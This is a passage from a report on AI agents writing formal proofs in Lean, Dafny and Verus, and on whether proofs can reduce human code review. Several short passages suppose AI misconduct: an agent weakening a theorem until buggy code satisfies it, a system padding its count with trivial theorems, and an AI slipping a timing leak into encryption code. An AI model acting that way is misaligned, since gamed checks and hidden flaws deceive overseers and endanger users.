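| Verus, code and proof | 2,166 | 30.9%, GPT-5 | 44.3% |
| Lean, code and proof | 2,361 | 17.9%, GPT-5 | 26.8% |
| – VERINA tasks among these | 189 | 15.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.4% |
| – CLEVER tasks among these | 161 | 3.7%, GPT-5 | 8.1% |
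| Lean, FVAPPS exercises | 4,006 | 38.0%, GPT-5 | 41.8% |

The success rates usually quoted, 82%, 44% and 27%, are from the last column. A user with one model would have done considerably worse.

Proofs are much harder for the models than code. Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs, and o3 likewise scored much higher on VERINA for code alone. Adding an English description to the specification made no significant difference on the VERINA tasks.

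Some of the accepted solutions solved the wrong problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes from each source in each language. About 9% of these had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated. The higher score on FVAPPS also reflects weaker specifications, which let more trivial programs pass.

Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success became less likely as the solution got longer. The length of the specification was a poor predictor of success, since a short statement can be very hard to prove.

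These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because all nine models date from 2025 or earlier and scores have been rising quickly. On DafnyBench, the best single score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in about a year. Newer benchmarks address some weaknesses of the older ones. *AlgoVeri* (2026) sets matching tasks on classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, which makes the languages easier to compare. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench as one of its two main tests. In Dalek Bench, models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing project, which is closer to a programmer's job than writing a single function from scratch.

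### Why Lean scores lower than Dafny

To verify `total` in Dafny, a model would write a loop and an invariant stating that the running total equals the sum of the elements read so far, and the solver would complete the proof. In Lean, the model has to find the equivalent fact, `addUp_correct`, and choose the induction and the tactics for each case. *AlgoVeri* calls the difficulty in Dafny and Verus a "syntax barrier" and the difficulty in Lean a "search barrier".

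Verus also uses a solver, but its best score was less than half of Dafny's, so the solver can't be the whole explanation. Verus checks Rust code, in which integers have a fixed size. A model that adds up 64-bit integers must prove that the total always fits in 64 bits, while Dafny's ordinary integers have no limit. Verus also separates the types used in specifications from those in running code, and it is a newer language with fewer examples for models to learn from.

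Bursuc and colleagues attribute Lean's low score mainly to training, since models have seen far more Lean mathematics than Lean programs. All the models together solved only 7.6% of the tasks based on the NumPy library, tasks that used Lean's new mvcgen tool. The test also put Lean at a disadvantage because the models saw the remaining goals at most five times on most tasks, while a person writing Lean sees them after every step. An agent with continuous access to Lean would probably do better, as such agents do in mathematics.

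De Moura argues that Lean's more detailed feedback will suit AI systems better in the long run. He created Lean, so he is not neutral, and the 2025 results favour Dafny for short programs. But models had only five attempts in those tests, too few to gain much from detailed feedback, so the results don't test his argument well.

### A textbook translated from Rocq to Lean

*Logical Foundations* is a textbook on programming and logic written for Rocq. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated all 1,276 of the textbook's statements into Lean and proved that the translations match the originals.

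A program called rocq-dove reads the Rocq text and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so nobody had to write a specification for each statement. An agent writes the Lean version, another tool converts that version back into Rocq, and the agent proves in Rocq that the result is equivalent to the original. Since any two true statements are logically equivalent, rocq-dove also requires the parts of the original and the translation to correspond.

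The agents translated 1,237 statements (97%) without human help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and the remaining 33 depended on them. A person translated the six by hand in about 15 hours, or two working days, and the agents then finished the rest. The agents relied heavily on how the work was divided. A model always failed when it tried to translate a statement together with more than nine others it depended on, so the agents were given finished translations of the earlier statements. Half of the statements with 14 to 16 new lines were easy for the agents, but none with 20 or more were.

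The agents translated the textbook's theorem statements from Rocq to Lean without their proofs. They proved that each Lean statement matches the Rocq one but did not prove the statements themselves in Lean, so describing the result as "1,276 verified theorems" would overstate it. Theorem Labs proposes that others use the unproved statements as a benchmark.

Theorem Labs estimates that the same job would have taken people 2.75 years, 350 times the human time that the agents' version took. Most of this estimate comes from past verification projects, including an operating system kernel and a compiler, in which one person verified a median of 2,558 lines a year. Theorem Labs says that the 215,000 lines of proof in lf-lean would take about 2.5 years at that rate, but dividing the two numbers gives 84 years. The 2.5-year figure fits the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements instead, and lines from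 a textbook aren't very comparable to lines from a kernel. The 15 hours counted for the agents' version also leave out the time spent building rocq-dove and the agents' software. The saving was clearly large, but the factor of 350 is a rough guess.

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker decides which parts of a program may use or change a piece of data. According to slides from a 2026 Lean talk, the work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. The reasoning about function calls alone took two days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long. The project required an expert to find new proof strategies.

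### Agents that choose their own theorems

Most existing code has no formal specification and no earlier version to check it against. Mistral AI tested whether Leanstral 1.5 could find bugs in such code. Aeneas translated Rust programs from 57 repositories into Lean, and Leanstral inferred the programmers' likely intent from the code and wrote it as properties to prove. Leanstral made four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it made four attempts to prove the property false.

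Leanstral reported 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to bugs, five of which had not yet been reported on GitHub. Lean can confirm that a program violates a property, but not that the program was meant to satisfy it, and in most of the other 36 cases the model had probably guessed wrongly what the code was for.

One of the bugs was in the Rust library varinteger, in a function that turns an unsigned number back into a signed one. The function adds 1 to its input, and if the input is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit number, the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits. The program then crashes in debug mode and silently gives a wrong result in release mode. Mistral AI says testing would typically miss this case, though the largest possible input is one of the first a careful tester tries.

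In Lean Squad, an automated workflow at GitHub, an AI system also chooses its own theorems. It studies a codebase, writes specifications for parts of it and proves theorems in Lean. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that the workflow produced over 1,200 checked theorems on three real codebases with "near-zero human involvement", and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems. A system that picks its own theorems can reach a high total with ones like this:

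```lean
def maxRetries : Nat := 5
theorem maxRetries_pos : 0 < maxRetries := by decide
```

This theorem would catch the mistake of setting the limit to 0, and not much else. A theorem stating that an autopilot never commands a speed above its limit, whatever its sensors report, would count the same in the total. Judging 1,200 theorems requires reading each statement and asking what mistake it would rule out.

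Leanstral has also proved a clearly useful theorem about an existing implementation of AVL trees, which keep data in order and rebalance as items are added and removed. It proved that the number of steps for insertion and deletion grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. For insertion, the bound is 48 steps per level of the tree plus a constant. The proof took 2.7 million tokens, and the model had to summarise its work and continue 22 times.

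### The conversion of zlib

Lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, began when Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert the original C code. De Moura reports that this took "minimal human guidance" and no special tools or training. Claude first wrote a readable version in Lean, then ran zlib's existing tests on it, then stated and proved its main properties. When de Moura described the project in February 2026, work was still under way to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

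The theorem that decompression restores the original data holds at every compression level, but at first it applied only to data smaller than one gibibyte. Claude's proof needed a limit on the number of steps, and Claude chose one large enough to finish the proof. In a later version, the caller sets the maximum size of the output, which is a more natural condition because a small malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory.

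This theorem covers only files that the Lean version compressed. De Moura relies on the test suite for the claim that the Lean version behaves like the original zlib, so his statement that AI "can convert production software to a verified form today" rests partly on tests. He also notes that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system, because it does one thing at a time and has a clear public standard.

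### SymCrypt: production code and a public standard

SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) reports complete proofs for SymCrypt's Rust versions of SHA-3 and ML-KEM. SHA-3 computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key that a quantum computer should not be able to recover. Test builds of Windows already use the Rust versions.

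Here the specification comes from published standards. ML-KEM includes a calculation on 256 numbers, which the standard describes as three nested loops. The Lean specification has the same three loops, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. The team can also run the specification on official examples. Aeneas translates the Rust function into Lean, and the main theorem is that the function gives the same result as the specification for every valid input. The proofs also cover the special versions of the Rust code for different processors.

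AI agents write and repair the proofs and help draft the Lean specifications. People write the Rust code, review the specifications and main theorem statements, build the tactics and direct the agents. The agents are not allowed to change the Rust code to make a proof easier. Microsoft Research says that agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, and the Lean slides quote Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Microsoft Research gives no figures for the agents' share of the proofs or the hours saved.

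*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies a similar approach to other production cryptography. It uses existing Lean libraries for the specifications and the provers Aristotle and Aleph for the proofs.

Cryptography suits this method unusually well because its functions are short and mistakes are serious enough to justify the effort. It also has precise public standards, which companies rarely have for software such as billing systems.

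### Slow tools for large programs

Generating verification conditions in Lean has been too slow for large programs. Andres Erbsen of Google wrote a small test to show the problem. The program reads a number b and copies it to a. It then repeats two instructions n times, written out in full with no loop:

```
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

Each pair of instructions doubles a and then subtracts b, so a always ends up equal to b. Each pair is equally easy to prove, so the total time should be proportional to n, but it grew faster than that with Lean's usual tools for writing tactics. If the time grew with the square of the program's length, for example, a program ten times as long would take a hundred times as much time.

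SymM, the framework that made Velvet faster, avoids repeating work from one instruction to the next. With it, the time stays proportional to n for n up to at least 1,000. The test has no loops or branches, so real programs may still be slower. Signal Shot, which aims to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code, will be a harder test. According to the slides, that project would be "too slow and painful" without SymM.

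### Keeping proofs valid when the code changes

A change to a program can break its proof even if the program still returns the same results. Suppose the first version of `total` had no running total, and a programmer later added one to save memory. The simple induction would no longer work, and someone would have to find `addUp_correct`. Proofs elsewhere in the project would still work if they used only the theorem that `total` equals `List.sum`. Any proof that relied on how `total` works inside might need repair too.

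De Moura says proofs by automatic solvers also often break when the solver is updated, or when a programmer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. A Lean proof can break after an update too, as the Fermat project found, but the error appears at a particular step, so an agent can start its repair there.

In SymCrypt, each change to the Rust code triggers a new Lean translation, and Lean checks the existing proofs against it. If a proof fails, the team has to find out whether the proof needs an update or the change introduced a bug. An agent that treats every failure as a proof to repair might weaken the theorem until the buggy code satisfies it, so a person should review any change to the main theorem statements. Engineers who don't know Lean can read the current theorems and assumptions on an automatically generated web page.

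Repairing proofs seems to be one of the things AI systems do best. In the Move project, Claude made most of the repairs after changes and handled the routine cases, while Sergey worked on the new ideas. But neither Microsoft nor Sergey has reported how much work this upkeep takes over years of changes, and a company that verifies its code has to keep repairing its proofs for as long as it develops the program.

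### Concurrency and outside systems

Most of the programs in these benchmarks and projects are single-threaded. When several threads share data, a proof has to cover every order in which their steps can run. Two threads of ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, and three can run in about 5.6 trillion. The proof usually relies on an invariant that every step of every thread preserves. Finding such an invariant is hard, and translating the program into ordinary Lean functions doesn't help much, because a function's result may depend on what another thread does while it runs.

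Veil, a tool that Sergey's group built on Lean, checks the design of protocols that run across several machines. If a property fails, Veil shows a sequence of events that breaks it. If the property holds, Veil can produce a full proof for any number of machines. While verifying a protocol called Rabia, the group found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification. De Moura reports that Claude Code can find most of the invariants for simpler protocols within minutes. These proofs cover only a protocol's design, so the programs that implement it need separate proofs.

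Programs also depend on hardware and on other people's software. SymCrypt's fastest routines use special processor instructions that Lean does not define. The team wrote a small Lean description of some of these instructions and reviewed it carefully. For others, it wrote Rust equivalents, which it can test against the manufacturer's documentation.

This works because processor instructions have detailed manuals and rarely change. A shop's website, by contrast, may depend on a payment company's service, which the company can change at any time. The shop's programmers can state their assumptions about the service as axioms and prove the rest. But if the company changes the service and an axiom becomes false, Lean will still accept the proofs, so the programmers will get no warning from it.

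## How much human code review a proof can replace

Most software teams have a second person read each change before accepting it. On GitHub and similar sites, the author submits the change as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions. If AI systems write changes faster than people can read them, review may limit how much a team can produce. A proof could then help by reducing how much code people need to read, in addition to ruling out bugs.

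### Is review the bottleneck?

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

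Some of this increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less.

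The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

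The company still reached its target despite slow review, because it accepted more changes without human review. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. These measures would miss security incidents, hard-to-maintain code, and bugs nobody has noticed yet.

Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, has less freedom to skip review because its security controls require a person to review every change. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) reports that Honeycomb's pull requests roughly doubled in a year while its engineering staff grew by about 40%. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the company, describes "a massive backlog" of changes waiting for review.

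In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

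Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that implies, suppose a single stage gives both inputs equal weight and starts with one unit of each. Its output is then

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort. If X grows without limit and H stays at 1, Y rises only to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Unlimited code would raise output by 26%.

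The study does not show how much of the shortfall is due to review. Testing, deciding what to launch and preparing a release also take human effort, and developers may put more changes into each release. Some of the extra code may also have little value, and a proof would not change that. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, a rate that has held steady since early 2024. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review. Reviewing AI-generated code may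 also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no such difference at their company.

Review is therefore a bottleneck for teams that insist on it, and other teams often do less of it. A proof might not save those other teams any time, but it could replace scrutiny that their code no longer gets.

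### What reviewers do besides finding bugs

| What a reviewer does | What a proof can take over |
|---|---|
| finds defects | wrong results that the specification rules out |
| checks security | any security property that someone has stated formally |
| judges the design | almost nothing |
| confirms that the change is wanted | nothing |
| learns how the code works and shares that knowledge | little, though a specification records what the code should do |

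A proof is better than a reviewer at ruling out code defects that violate the specification. LeadDev cites a 2008 study by Capers Jones in which formal inspections, a thorough kind of review, found 60–65% of hidden defects, while most kinds of testing found about 30%. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties stated in the theorem.

Proofs can establish some security properties. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura imagines an AI system rewriting an encryption library and adding a branch that depends on bits of the secret key. The code would pass every ordinary test, but an attacker could work out the key by timing the program. Requiring a proof that running time does not depend on the key would expose the problem, provided that the formal model includes timing. But a human reviewer may notice a risk that nobody thought to specify, such as a new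 log file that records passwords.

Design is mostly a matter of judgement. Lean will accept a correct function even if it duplicates one elsewhere in the project, will be hard to extend later, or implements a feature the customer asked the team to remove.

Sharing knowledge of the code matters because someone has to repair the system when it fails, and a proof would not give engineers that knowledge. Fong-Jones worries about production code that "zero people" understand, not even its author or reviewer. Some Honeycomb teams now have several engineers direct an AI system together, which meets the review requirement and leaves more than one person familiar with the result.

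### Where the "95 to 99%" figure comes from

The blog post *Why Lean?* reports that 95–99% of proofs in Lean need no human review, and that, read naively, this implies reviewers would be 20 to 100 times more efficient. The 95–99% figure comes from *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026), which reports a narrower result.

Lean Atlas draws a graph of a project's definitions and theorems, with an arrow from each one to those it uses. A reviewer picks a main theorem, and the tool's Lean Compass component follows the arrows to list what the reviewer should read. It ignores arrows from a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked it. It follows arrows from the theorem's statement and from inside each definition, because a mistake in a definition can change what the statement means. It also lists every axiom. For `even_plus_even`, the earlier theorem about even numbers, the list would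 contain the theorem's statement and the definition of `IsEven`.

Yanahama and Sannai measured how much this shortens the list for selected theorems in six projects:

| Project | Subject | Average reduction in items to read |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | prime numbers | 99% |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 96% |
| Brownian Motion | probability | 94% |
| PhysLib | theoretical physics | 69% |
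| FLT | six milestones in Buzzard's Fermat project | 60% |
| XMSS | security of digital signatures | 27% |

The familiar figure comes from the first three projects, which consist mostly of proofs. For one theorem about Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, the list shrank from 227 items to 14. XMSS consists mostly of definitions, so few items drop off its list.

The percentages are shares of definitions and theorems, not of lines or hours. The 14 items left could take longer to understand than many of the 213 removed. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure reading time, but they propose an experiment with mathematicians as future work. They also assume Lean's standard library and Mathlib are correct and leave them out of the count.

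That assumption is reasonable for Mathlib, where people review every contribution. It is less reasonable for the AI-generated libraries in *Lean Census* (2026), some of which have millions of lines and little human review. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for economics, says that, ideally, not every reader of a paper would have to check a shared definition such as "convex".

#### Applying the idea to programs

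The figure is even less relevant to code review, because Lean Compass removes proofs from the list and keeps programs. The earlier theorem `total_correct` states that `total xs = xs.sum`. Because this statement mentions `total`, the tool would list both `total` and `addUp`, the function it calls, which are the whole program. But a person can see that the theorem establishes the result for every list, however the program computes it, and can skip the code if only the result matters.

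Another way to keep the code off the list is to leave the program out of the statement:

```lean
theorem total_exists : ∃ f : List Nat → Nat, ∀ xs, f xs = xs.sum :=
  ⟨total, total_correct⟩
```

A theorem can state that there is a function that adds up every list correctly. The program itself then appears only in the proof, so a reviewer can ignore it, but someone must still confirm that users run that same program.

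*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems of this form for quantum algorithms. People write or review the problem statement and a list of the operations a quantum computer may perform, with the resources each one uses. AI agents then write the algorithm and prove that it solves the problem within the stated limits. The proof needs to link correctness to resource use, because an agent could otherwise prove that one circuit is correct and count the operations in a different one.

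For nine algorithms, a reviewer who trusts the shared framework has to read less than 1% of the source lines. If nobody has audited the framework, the share is between 1.4% and 11.9%. These percentages are small partly because the total includes every library file that the algorithm imports, even definitions and proofs it doesn't use, so line counts are more informative. For an attack on RSA-2048 encryption, the reviewer would have to read about 830 of 192,975 lines (0.43%), or about 4,400 without an audited framework.

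### How much time a proof could save

The figures below are assumptions, because no published measurements give reliable reading speeds for specifications. If a reviewer reads ordinary code at 300 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes 3.3 hours. If a proof covers 900 of those lines, the reviewer reads only the other 100 lines and a 100-line specification. At 60 lines an hour for the specification, this takes 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 hours, a saving of 40%.

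The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Lines of specification | Speed of reading it (lines per hour) | Lines of unproved code | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 0.7 hours |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 2.0 hours |
| 180 | 60 | 100 | 3.3 hours |
| 100 | 60 | 500 | 3.3 hours |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 3.7 hours |

The saving disappears if the specification reaches 180 lines or if half the code remains unproved. The proof makes review slower at a reading speed of 30 lines an hour.

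At the original speeds, a line of specification takes five times as long to read as a line of code, so a specification saves time only if it is less than a fifth as long as the code it covers. The specifications for the short exercises in VERINA are too long to save time, because the median specification is almost half as long as the median program.

Proofs save more review time when the code changes but the specification does not. Suppose developers rewrite the 900 proved lines three times to make them faster. Reviewers would need another nine hours to read the new versions without proofs. If each version were proved, they would not have to read it for correctness, and a program could confirm that the specification had not changed.

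The total saving also depends on how much review time goes to code that can be specified. If such code takes 30% of review time and proofs cut that time by 90%, total review time falls by 27%. If proofs cut it by only 40%, as in the first example, the total falls by 12%. A reviewer whose workload had doubled, like those at He and colleagues' company, would still have almost one and a half times the original load after a 27% cut. The load would return to its original level only if specifiable code took 56% of review time and proofs cut that time by 90%.

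The calculation leaves out the time people spend writing specifications or deciding what to do when a proof fails. It also assumes that reviewers would skip the proved code and that the specification contains none of the omissions described earlier.

### Who expects proofs to replace reading

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, mainly because he expects AI to make proofs take far less work. The proof of the operating system kernel seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. A person reading 300 lines an hour could get through the C code in 29 hours, so nobody would have written such a proof just to avoid reviewing the code.

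Kleppmann expects that people will eventually ignore AI-generated code, as they now ignore compiler-generated machine code. Programmers can ignore machine code because their source code already determines what the program computes, but a specification often determines much less. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to specifications, but he thinks writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

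De Moura likewise expects specification to become the central work of engineering. He told The Peterman Pod that if people no longer write most of the code, it doesn't matter much how the code is written. He expects people to keep deciding what they want. For a voting system or a medical device, that decision involves values as well as logic, and a public specification would at least let others examine it.

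He also gives an example of the method's limits from his own work. Lean's kernel can be fully specified, but he says it isn't clear what the specification of Lean as a whole would be. Users of its `simp` tactic, for instance, keep asking for new behaviour and more control, so the requirements keep changing.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) makes the case mostly for mathematics. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check, but the theorem's statement is short, so a person can check the statement and leave the proof to Lean. Reviewers would still have to understand the statement, definitions and assumptions, and he warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. He extends the idea to almost anything people care about, even love, which he thinks could in principle be described formally. This is optimistic for software,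 where the specification is rarely as short relative to the code as Fermat's statement is relative to its proof.

A LeadDev article accepts that formal verification is the most rigorous way to check code but questions whether most teams can use it soon. Someone has to interpret vague business requirements and decide what should happen in unusual cases. The article argues that AI cannot do this yet, and that developers who only write prompts and inspect the output may lose the judgement this work requires. The claim that AI cannot do it is too strong, since models already write sound specifications for some small, clearly described tasks. However, business software usually lacks such clear descriptions.

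*Why Lean?* raises a different objection, that proofs move security weaknesses instead of removing them. If attackers can't break the proved part of a system, they will look at its unproved boundaries. One of the paper's examples is a library for verifying the circuits used in certain cryptographic proofs. Lean proves the circuits correct, but unverified code converts them to another format before anyone runs them. Reviewers of such a system would do best to use the time the Lean proofs save them to check the conversion code.

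Kleppmann, de Moura and Miranda all expect people to keep checking specifications, and LeadDev accepts that proofs can establish correctness once a specification exists. They disagree mainly about how much software will have specifications short and stable enough to be worth checking, which varies greatly between kinds of code.

### Code that suits the method

The method works best when a short specification covers a lot of code, stays the same for years, and rules out expensive mistakes. Several kinds of software fit this description:

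- **Parsers**, which turn a file or message into structured data. A public standard usually defines the format, and one useful theorem is that writing data out and reading it back returns the original.
- **Cryptography**, where a slow textbook version can serve as the specification for a fast one.
- **Access rules.** A team can state in a line or two that the system must never grant a request that a rule forbids.
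- **Compilers.** The specification describes what programs mean, and the compiler must preserve that meaning. The specification of Axon, a compiler written and verified in Lean with Claude Code, is about 200 lines long, according to *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026). The assembler, linker, operating system and hardware remain unverified.
- **Storage engines.** De Moura suggests proving that a crash during a write can never corrupt a database. Reviewers find such faults hard to spot because a crash can happen at any point.

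Proof is poorly suited to user interfaces. A team can prove that a button sends the right request, but not that people will find the button. Fong-Jones says that interface changes are much harder to validate than infrastructure changes, and that this is why Honeycomb's platform teams experiment with AI more than its product teams do. Proof also suits prototypes poorly, since their purpose is to find out what the specification should be. Code that mainly passes data between outside services is a poor fit too, because most of its bugs come from wrong assumptions about those services.

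Many programs contain both kinds of code. An online shop might prove that its discount calculation never produces a negative price, and still have people review the page that displays the price. De Moura recommends formalising software when it is critical to safety or when its developers don't understand it well. Formalising poorly understood code also helps with review, because a developer who has to state what the code should do often learns how it works.

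### An experiment that would decide the matter

There seems to be no published controlled study of how long people take to review the same code with and without a proof. A study by He and colleagues looked at review without proofs, and Yanahama and Sannai counted what people would have to read but did not time anyone. Theorem Labs' estimate of the labour saved in lf-lean covers translation and proof, not review. *SaltBench* (2026) includes a controlled test of how well AI models, rather than people, understand Lean code written by two different methods. The models scored at least 97% on both versions, which left little room for a difference to show.

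A better study would have professional developers review real changes from several kinds of software, with each review randomly assigned to one of two conditions. In one, the reviewer would get the code and its tests. In the other, the reviewer would also get a specification and a checked proof, and could skip the proved code. Every developer should work under both conditions, on different changes, so that differences in reading speed don't distort the comparison.

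The researchers should plant three kinds of known faults. Some would be ordinary bugs in the code, which in the second condition would lie outside the part the proof covers. Some would be design or security faults that no theorem covers. The rest would be specifications that are too weak, each with a program that satisfies the specification but does the wrong thing. A reviewer who trusts proofs too much would probably miss the last kind.

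The study should record the time spent, the faults found, and the time needed to write the specifications. A few weeks later, the same developers should try to modify the code, which would show how much understanding they lost by not reading it.

The number of reviews needed depends on how much review times vary. Suppose one review in six takes more than 2.2 times as long as the typical one. If the reviews were independent, about 40 in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction in review time, and detecting a 20% reduction would take about 200 in each. If reviewers with proofs were faster and found as many faults, teams could safely drop some reading of code. If they spent the same time on the specification instead, the proofs would have shifted the work without reducing it. If they were faster but missed more of the planted design and specification faults, the proofs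 would have saved time but made the review worse.
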